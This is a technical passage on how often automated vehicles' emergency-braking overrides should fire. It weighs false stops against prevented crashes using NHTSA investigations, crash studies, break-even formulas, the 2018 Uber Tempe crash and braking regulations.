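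The ratio is difficult to interpret because the study omits the number of activations. It would be about the same with 101 justified activations and one false one as with 10,100 and 100. False activations would have occurred once in 10 million kilometres in the first case and once every 100,000 kilometres in the second. If there was only one false activation, the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 18 to 1.

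"Justified" also has a looser meaning here than for an override. The reviewers judged whether the danger warranted braking, not whether the driver would have crashed without it. If the driver would have avoided the collision in 90 of every 100 activations the reviewers approved, the stricter definition would change the ratio from 100 justified activations per false one to 10 justified per 91 false. This difference in definition, along with the rarity of real hazards, helps explain how a road test can produce mostly justified activations when the simulated lidar brake described earlier would produce mostly false ones.

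The accident comparison is a better guide to the brake's overall effect because it covers accidents that happened after the brakes were connected. Li Auto counted accidents using customers' reports and impact sensors in the cars' bodies. Such sensors can also register a crash from behind, so the total may include some harm from false braking, but the study doesn't break the total down.

Chance is unlikely to explain a 35% improvement if each group had at least 86 accidents. The larger uncertainty is whether the groups were comparable, because Wang and colleagues do not describe how they matched them for roads, seasons, car models or other software changes. They say a compliance review prevented them from publishing absolute counts, so nobody outside the company can check the calculation.

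The results also come from cars with human drivers, who might have braked in time without the system or cancelled a false activation. A developer of a driverless car therefore cannot use the 35% figure or the 100-to-1 ratio as a forecast.

### Cruise and Zoox

US regulators have investigated what happens when automated cars brake hard in traffic. Their records are evidence about the consequences of hard braking, but not about how often a safety monitor triggers it falsely, because they cover braking by the whole driving system and do not separate out the monitor's overrides.

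NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022 after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard and a road user approaching quickly from behind hit it. All three cars had a safety driver. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the record that closed the case, covers 7,632 hard-braking events. The agency selected them by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. It concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and caused an injury.

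Ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events is about one crash per 763 events, which can serve as a rough input to a break-even calculation. With so few crashes, the true figure could be between about one in 400 and one in 1,600. This ratio is not the risk per false stop, because the events include necessary braking. If all 10 crashes followed unnecessary braking and only a tenth of the events were unnecessary, the risk would be one in 76. The record also omits distance driven, so it can't be used to calculate a rate per kilometre.

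Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its vehicles in August 2024 but disputed the agency's conclusion. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes unexpected braking as very rare and much less frequent than among human drivers, but gives no rates. The company identified eight collisions that might be related to the braking, compared with the agency's 10. It attributed the braking to wrong predictions of where a close follower would go, less precise sensor measurements at very short range, and false dangers ahead.

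NHTSA also examined cars that had stopped and could not continue, and found that none of these immobilisations led to a crash or an injury. The risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. Insurance Journal, carrying a Reuters report, applied the "no crash or injuries" finding to all the incidents, although the same article reports 10 crashes. These findings suggest that an override should switch on the hazard lights when it stops the car, but they do not establish that blocking a lane is safe.

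In a smaller but similar case, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three involved injuries. One did not meet the conditions for mandatory crash reporting, so a search of the public crash reports alone would have missed it. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles. NHTSA also collected data on the company's hard-braking events, but the record does not include the number of events.

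NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) lists two situations in which the Zoox cars might brake unexpectedly: a motorcyclist approaching rapidly from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Braking makes the first situation more dangerous. Suppose a motorcyclist is 10 metres behind a car and travelling 15 km/h faster. They collide after 2.4 seconds if neither changes speed, but after 1.2 seconds if the car brakes at 7.5 m/s², which may be less time than the motorcyclist needs to react. A monitor must therefore distinguish objects the car is approaching from those catching up with it, since braking helps only with the former.

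### Tesla's "phantom braking"

The Tesla investigation involved many more reports and covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), owners reported that their cars slowed suddenly with no vehicle or obstacle ahead, often on fast roads with shadows in sunny weather. The agency counted about 25,900 incident reports after removing duplicates, identified no collisions, and closed the case in June 2026 without a recall.

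The reports concern adaptive cruise control and Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems. According to the record, the alleged defect is separate from automatic emergency braking, so it is even less directly comparable with an override than the robotaxi cases are.

Complaints declined after software updates in early 2022. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. But complaint counts are a poor measure of how often the cars braked falsely, because they also rose after recalls and media coverage. NHTSA says it closed the case without concluding that the cars have no safety defect.

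### Why some braking led to crashes

| | Cruise | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1,194 | 258 | 695,000 |
| Events in the record | 7,632 hard-braking events, necessary or not | Number not given | About 25,900 reports of unexpected slowing |
| Crashes | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Crashes with injuries | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Outcome | Recall in August 2024 | Recall in March 2025 | Closed without a recall in June 2026 |

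Part of the difference comes from how the investigations started. NHTSA opened the Cruise and Zoox cases because of collisions, and the Tesla case because of complaints about unexpected slowing. The sources of the event reports also differ, since Cruise's events came from vehicle data and most of Tesla's from people who reported the braking. Comparing crashes per event across the companies would therefore be misleading.

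The most obvious physical difference is how hard the cars brake. Tesla owners typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds, without stopping. Losing 24 km/h in two seconds is an average deceleration of 3.3 m/s², less than half that of an emergency stop. If the driver behind does not react, the gap shrinks by 6.7 metres, about half as much as it would in a full stop from 50 km/h.

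Hard impacts are more dangerous at higher speeds, but drivers on fast roads often leave more distance between cars. At 110 km/h, a car following one second behind has a gap of 31 metres, and the slowing in the Tesla example uses up only about a fifth of it. An emergency stop from 50 km/h, by comparison, uses up nearly all of a one-second gap. A full stop from 110 km/h would be extremely dangerous, so the Tesla record does not show that false emergency braking is safe on motorways.

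The Tesla drivers could also end the slowing themselves, and usually did so by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless car depends on its rule for releasing the brakes.

Finally, cyclists and motorcyclists often follow closely in cities and have no bodywork to protect them. Suppose a cyclist is riding 5 metres behind a car, both at 25 km/h. The car brakes to a stop at 7.5 m/s², while the cyclist takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². The cyclist hits the stationary car at 22 km/h. This helps explain why seven of the 14 robotaxi crashes caused injuries.

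Operators could make future records much more useful by logging which component commanded each hard braking event, how hard the car braked, and the distance and speed of the nearest following vehicle. They could then rerun each event with the policy in control to determine which overrides were false.

Later robotaxi investigations have focused on behaviour other than unnecessary braking. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* describes a 2026 investigation into whether a recall stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses illegally, and another into a car that hit a child. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* mentions a study by Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, which found that driverless cars sometimes stop abruptly for no reason.

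### False activations of ordinary emergency brakes

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars is closer to an override than the Tesla case is, because a separate system takes over the brakes. Its failures show that false activations can cause crashes even when a human is driving.

Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles in 2026 because software in the front camera could apply the brakes suddenly. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* reports 376 incidents over 18 months. In four of them, a vehicle following closely hit the braking car, allegedly causing four injuries in total. Hyundai described the software as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes. Such tuning makes the same trade-off as a low trigger threshold.

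Two NHTSA investigations of Honda vehicles involve similar complaints. For the Accord and CR-V, the agency listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to inadvertent emergency braking. Injury incidents may outnumber crashes because sudden braking can hurt occupants without a collision. For the Insight and Passport, the agency counted 475 reports among an estimated 295,125 vehicles, with three complaints alleging a crash. Both sets of figures date from when NHTSA upgraded the cases to more detailed engineering analyses, so they are allegations, not final findings.

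Heavy trucks have also had false braking. A 2023 investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks started with hundreds of reports of false activations, according to Land Line. Twenty-four of the reports involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. In November 2026, the truckmaker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 vehicles because their software did not save the radar's settings correctly. The radar reverted to a default position too far to the left and could mistake objects in the left lane for obstacles ahead. A team using an independent monitor should therefore check the sensor's alignment after every software update, because even a perfect detection algorithm will brake for objects in the wrong lane if the mounting position is wrong.

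None of these records is enough to calculate the crash risk per false activation. In the Hyundai case, about 1% of the reports described a crash, but drivers are more likely to report an activation that ended in a crash, so the share among all false activations is probably lower.

These failures have also affected regulation. A US rule was due to require automatic emergency braking on new passenger vehicles from 2029, but Land Line reports that NHTSA has postponed the deadline by two years because the technology had progressed less than expected.

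### Crashes prevented by production brakes

The benefit of these systems is much better documented than the harm. The largest estimates come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 US states. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they hit another vehicle from behind. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023.

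PARTS's follow-up on injuries, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025), found a reduction of 49.1% for all such crashes and 55.3% for those with moderate or worse injuries. Cars with pedestrian emergency braking had only 8.5% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The estimated reduction for fatal or serious injuries was 10.0%, but the sample was too small to establish it reliably.

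PARTS could not measure how far each vehicle had driven, so it used quasi-induced exposure, which compares the crashes a system should prevent with control crashes it should not affect. If cars without automatic emergency braking have 100 relevant crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it have 50, the estimated reduction is 50%. If the system makes control crashes more common, for example by stopping the car suddenly in traffic, the estimate will be too high.

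An override of a learned policy could prevent far more or far less than 49% of the policy's rear-end crashes, mainly because a neural network and a distracted human fail in different situations. The 49% may also include crashes avoided because drivers braked in response to a collision warning, which every car in the study with emergency braking had. On the other hand, the measured benefit could be too low, because the data show whether a car left the factory with the system but not whether it was on at the time of the crash.

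### Being hit from behind

PARTS counted crashes in which the equipped vehicle hit another, so its figures do not show whether automated braking makes a car more likely to be hit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides some evidence on this for driverless cars. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles (80 million kilometres) without a driver.

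Robotaxi companies have to report many minor contacts that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, and included the doubtful cases in their estimates.

| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
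|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

The 40% reduction is based on 13 crashes. Its 95% interval runs from 65% below the human drivers' rate to 3% above it, so a large increase is unlikely, but the result does not firmly establish an improvement. Waymo's record therefore gives no sign that preventing frontal crashes has to mean being hit from behind much more often, although it covers the whole driving system and does not isolate the effect of its safety checks.

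Braking may still have contributed to individual crashes. Teoh and colleagues examined 53 front-to-rear crashes across all the robotaxi companies, each serious enough that someone might have reported it. They judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven, but it was the striking vehicle in only three of the 53. In at least four crashes, therefore, it may have been mainly responsible without hitting the vehicle ahead, possibly because it braked suddenly.

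The comparison also leaves out the kind of following road users injured in the Cruise and Zoox cases, because the researchers put every crash involving a cyclist or motorcyclist in a separate category, even if the rider had hit the back of the car. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists and one with a motorcyclist. The cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Four crashes are too few to show whether driverless cars endanger the people most likely to be hurt by a sudden stop.

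## Deciding how many unnecessary stops to accept

A more sensitive trigger also causes more false interventions, so a team has to decide how many unnecessary stops to accept for each crash prevented. The answer depends on how common real hazards are and how serious the consequences of a missed hazard and a false intervention are.

### The trade-off curve

Engineers plot the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. The resulting receiver operating characteristic curve starts at the bottom left, where the brake never fires, and ends at the top right, where it always does. It usually rises steeply and then flattens, because some hazards are easier than others to distinguish from harmless cases.

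Hiratsuka and colleagues compared three settings on recorded runs, and each setting gives one point on such a curve. The last column shows how many percentage points of recall each step adds per percentage point of false positives.

| Setting | Harmless runs with false braking | Front collisions caught at least 1 s early | Slope from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brake | 0% | 0% | |
| Strictest | 24% | 59% | 2.4 |
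| Chosen for the car | 31% | 71% | 1.9 |
| Loosest | 61% | 88% | 0.56 |

Let *h* be the share of cases that are real hazards, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. If a missed hazard costs *C*_m and a false intervention costs *C*_f, the average cost per case is:

*h*(1 − *r*)*C*_m + (1 − *h*)*f C*_f

Loosening the trigger raises *r* by Δ*r* and *f* by Δ*f*. This lowers the average cost as long as:

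Δ*r* / Δ*f* > ((1 − *h*) / *h*) × (*C*_f / *C*_m)

The best setting is the last one whose slope exceeds a required value, which is the ratio of harmless runs to collisions, divided by how many times worse a missed hazard is than a false stop. The recordings contained 62 harmless runs and 41 front collisions, so if the two errors are equally bad, the required slope is 62/41, or 1.5, and the chosen setting is best. If a missed hazard were ten times as bad as a false stop, the required slope would be 0.15 and the loosest setting would be best.

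In real traffic, harmless runs far outnumber hazardous ones. Suppose the ratio is 10,000 to 1, and a missed hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as a false stop. The required slope is then 10, which none of the settings reaches, so this brake would do more harm than good. The team would need a more accurate monitor, or a milder response that makes each false intervention less harmful.

Retraining the policy also changes the best trigger setting. If the policy's collisions halve and the remaining ones are no harder to catch, the required slope doubles and the trigger should become stricter. The slopes are uncertain because the step from the strictest setting to the chosen one is based on 5 collisions and 4 harmless runs.

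### The safety break-even

Delay aside, a false stop matters because it can cause a crash. Let *P* be the number of crashes the brake prevents and *F* the number of false interventions. Let *q* be the chance that a false intervention causes a crash, and *s* the severity of a prevented crash divided by the severity of a caused one. The brake reduces total harm while:

*P* × *s* > *F* × *q*, or *F* / *P* < *s* / *q*

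*P* should be a net figure, because justified braking can cause a crash from behind too.

The only available figure for *q* is a rough one from the Cruise record, which has one contributed crash per 763 hard-braking events. The table shows the break-even point for that figure and for some alternatives.

| Chance of a crash per false stop | Severity ratio | False stops per prevented crash at break-even |
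|---|---|---|
| 1 in 763 | 1 | 763 |
| 1 in 7,630 | 1 | 7,630 |
| 1 in 763 | 5 | 3,815 |
| 1 in 763 | 0.5 | 382 |
| 1 in 76 | 1 | 76 |

If one encounter in 100,000 were a real hazard, Pan and colleagues' lidar brake would make about 1,470 false interventions per justified one. With a 1 in 763 chance of a crash per false intervention, the brake would cause 1.9 crashes for each one it prevented, even if every justified intervention prevented a crash. If that chance were 1 in 7,630, the brake would cause 0.19 crashes for each one prevented and would be clearly useful.

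With a risk of 1 in 763 and equal severity, that brake helps only if more than about one encounter in 52,000 is a real hazard. If the policy improves enough that real hazards become rarer than this, the same brake becomes harmful.

The figure of 763 is a weak basis for such a decision. It includes necessary braking, and a driver who can see the reason for a stop may react sooner than one who cannot. Not all of the events were full stops, and they came from one company's cars in city traffic. A team should therefore calculate the break-even for a range of values and replace those values with its own measurements as soon as it can.

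Official crash statistics give a sense of the severity ratio. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the final US rule of May 2024, nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in 2019, or about one death per 1,200 crashes. In the same year, 6,272 pedestrians died and about 76,000 were injured, or about one death per 13 pedestrians killed or injured.

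Measured by deaths alone, hitting a pedestrian is about 90 times as severe as an average rear-end crash. A brake that prevents pedestrian collisions could make about 70,000 false stops per prevented collision before it did more harm than good. If the brake mainly prevents collisions with other vehicles, the severity ratio is close to 1, because it prevents and causes the same kind of crash. The ratio of 90 is probably too high for a robotaxi, since 4 of the 10 crashes in the Cruise record injured a vulnerable road user.

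### Adding lost time

A false stop that causes no crash still costs time. If a caused crash costs *K*, an hour of the car's time is worth *v*, and each false stop loses *R* hours, the brake is worthwhile while:

*F* / *P* < *sK* / (*qK* + *vR*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a crash costs $100,000 and an hour of delay costs $50. If each false stop carries a 1 in 763 risk of a crash, its expected crash cost is $131. The delay costs 8 cents if the car drives on at once, 91 cents after a one-minute wait and $8.41 after a ten-minute wait, so lost time hardly affects the decision in this example.

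Passengers' delay matters more when false stops are less likely to cause a crash. If 1 in 7,630 false stops causes one, the expected crash cost per false stop falls to $13, and including a ten-minute wait lowers the break-even from 7,630 false stops per prevented crash to about 4,600. The calculation leaves out the delay to people queueing behind the stopped car, which may be longer in total than the passengers' own.

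It is better to report hours lost and crashes prevented separately before combining them, so that whoever approves the brake can choose their own weight for lost time or refuse to trade it against injuries.

### Safety as a fixed limit

Many safety requirements set a maximum crash rate instead of putting a price on each crash. The team then looks for the setting that meets that limit and loses the least driving time.

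Suppose the policy alone would crash in 10 of every million encounters, and the limit is 5. At the lidar brake's error rates, 2.4 of those crashes would remain, and the brake would make about 11,200 false interventions. If each false intervention has a 1 in 763 chance of causing a crash, they add about 15 crashes, and the total of about 17 is higher than the 10 expected without the brake. If the chance is 1 in 7,630, the total is 3.9, which is within the limit.

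In the first case, the team could not justify operating the car with this brake, whatever price it put on time, so it would have to improve the policy, the monitor or the response. In the second case, it could make the trigger stricter until the total approached 5, which would reduce false stops but miss more hazards. If the team weighed costs instead, it might prefer to keep the lower crash rate.

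The limit has to cover crashes the brake causes as well as those it fails to prevent. A limit on missed hazards alone would push the team towards the most sensitive setting. On the GatedVLA recordings, catching 80% of front collisions early required that setting, which braked falsely in 61% of the harmless runs.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car from a Volvo XC90, and one operator sat behind the wheel. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

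ATG was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so its software suppressed braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. ATG relied on the operator to take over, but the software gave no alert when the suppression began.

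After that second, the car braked only if its maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

| Time before impact | What the driving software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switched its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, discarding her past positions each time |
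| 1.5 s | Placed an unknown, stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Predicted a bicycle in the car's path and began suppressing braking |
| 0.2 s | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | Returned control when the operator turned the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres away when the suppression began. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at roughly 28 km/h.

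However, removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to achieve this. Under the limit of 5 m/s³, the braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted later, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. Softening the onset of braking to make false alarms less unpleasant can remove most of the benefit of an emergency stop.

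Braking to soften the impact would have made little difference here, because only 0.2 seconds remained, but a general rule against it is hard to defend. By the end of the suppression, the hazard had persisted for a full second, so a false alarm was less likely than at the start, and the harm from not braking was greater.

The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which ATG switched off whenever its software drove. The two companies said this was because the radars operated on the same frequencies and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this brake would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

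NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed ATG's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The board accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in an error-prone system. But it found that the risk was increased both by not braking when a crash was unavoidable and by switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it.

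ATG had some reason for concern. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The report does not establish how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

After the crash, ATG removed the suppression in stages and kept Volvo's brake switched on. It reported no increase in false hard braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about what would have happened at 45 mph.

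### What FMVSS 127 requires

The US standard for emergency braking in new light vehicles, FMVSS 127, sets requirements for both missed hazards and false activations. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (text as of August 2026) requires a car to stop without touching a stationary vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h if the driver does nothing. If the driver brakes somewhat, the range extends to 100 km/h. The car must also avoid pedestrian dummies, including in the dark.

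Two tests cover false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes the other, in which the car passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce.

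A car could therefore brake at 2 m/s² for every steel plate and still pass. The tests also exclude many of the conditions that provoke false braking. The track is dry and nearly flat, with no bridges or signs overhead, and cars are not tested in fog or facing a low sun. Land Line reports that truck drivers commenting on a separate proposal for heavy vehicles described false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guard rails on a curve.

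The standard also does not limit false stops per hour or per kilometre, and passing a few runs is weak evidence that the rate is low. Even ten clean passes over the plate would be compatible with false braking on up to 26% of passes.

The standard nearly bans an off switch. Manufacturers may offer one only in police vehicles, although the brake may switch off in certain modes, such as towing. The brake must return to its default setting the next time the car starts, except in low-speed off-road driving.

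### Objections and the state of the rule in late 2026

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the US, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. NHTSA responded that November by clarifying the warning signals and correcting an error in a pedestrian test. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, this left the standard largely unchanged, and the group's president predicted that it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". In January 2025 the group asked a federal court to review the rule. The group called stopping without contact from up to 62 mph (100 km/h) unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.

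The physics partly supports the carmakers' complaint. To stop from 80 km/h at 7.5 m/s², with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, a car must trigger the brake 1.7 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. A driver can move 2 metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds, so the system has to brake while many drivers could still steer around the obstacle, and some of those activations will be false.

NHTSA originally answered that the technology was ready. In its May 2024 rule, it noted that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided contact, even above the test speeds then in use. It estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. NHTSA also considered two alternatives to the false-activation track tests, documentation of how the manufacturer controls false braking and stored data on activations, but kept the tests. For an override,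 stored data would be more useful because it could show how often the brake fires in ordinary traffic.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Until it adopts the change, 2029 remains the legal deadline. The court case has been on hold since February 2025.

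### UN Regulation 152

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and light vans in the countries that apply it. Its introduction states that no approval process can cover all traffic conditions, and that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. This aim is sensible, but it includes no number a team could test against, and a driverless car has nobody on board to switch the system off.

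An appendix to the regulation lists scenarios for assessing false reactions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan objected that the scenarios came from the rules for heavy vehicles on highways and that nobody had checked whether they suited light vehicles in cities. An amendment that took effect in September 2021 revised the assessment and added provisions for automatic deactivation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. India's standard, AISC's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System* (2026), refers to the UN regulation and also has an appendix of false-reaction scenarios.

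### How readily to brake

The case for braking readily is that a missed hazard can kill, while most false stops only cause delay. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety argues along these lines against postponing the US deadline for automatic emergency braking, saying the delay "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The argument is strongest for pedestrians, because missing one does much more harm than stopping unnecessarily. It is weaker for a car in dense traffic, because each additional stop exposes the people behind to a crash they did nothing to cause.

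Pan and colleagues instead treat the brake as a last resort. This limits injuries to people behind the car and gives drivers less reason to switch the brake off. At GatedVLA's loosest setting, the brake would catch fewer collisions across the fleet than at the chosen setting if drivers switched it off in more than a fifth of cars. A robotaxi operator could switch it off across its whole fleet at once.

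The Tempe crash illustrates the weakness of this approach. For more than four seconds, ATG's software failed to predict the pedestrian's path, and emergency braking then depended on a human who was not watching. Limiting overrides is easier to justify if the team has measured how often the policy recovers without them.

Better perception and prediction can reduce both missed hazards and false stops. ATG simulated the Tempe crash with its later software, which kept track of the pedestrian when her classification changed and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. The software predicted the collision from about 88 metres away, where a deceleration of about 2.3 m/s² could have stopped the car, so the team would not have had to choose between violent braking and none. Cruise's remedy also included better perception, prediction and planning, and according to NHTSA, its data showed that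 hard braking decreased afterwards.

Improvement takes time, though, and cars already on the road need a threshold today.

Part of this disagreement disappears once the threshold can vary with the situation. Suppose braking would prevent the collision if the hazard is real, but causes a crash from behind with probability *q* either way. If the policy would crash with probability *p*, braking reduces expected harm when:

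*p* > *q* / *s*

If hard braking has a 1 in 763 chance of causing a crash as severe as the one it would prevent, the car should brake once the collision ahead is more than 0.13% likely. If a cyclist is following so closely that braking has a 50% chance of causing such a crash, the threshold rises to 50%. If nobody is behind, lost time is the only reason not to brake.

Using this rule directly would make the brake depend on rear sensors and on probabilities that are hard to estimate. A false detection behind the car could suppress a necessary stop, much as ATG's one-second delay did. A safer compromise is to let traffic behind the car affect how early and how gently the car starts to brake, but keep a fixed point beyond which it always brakes fully.
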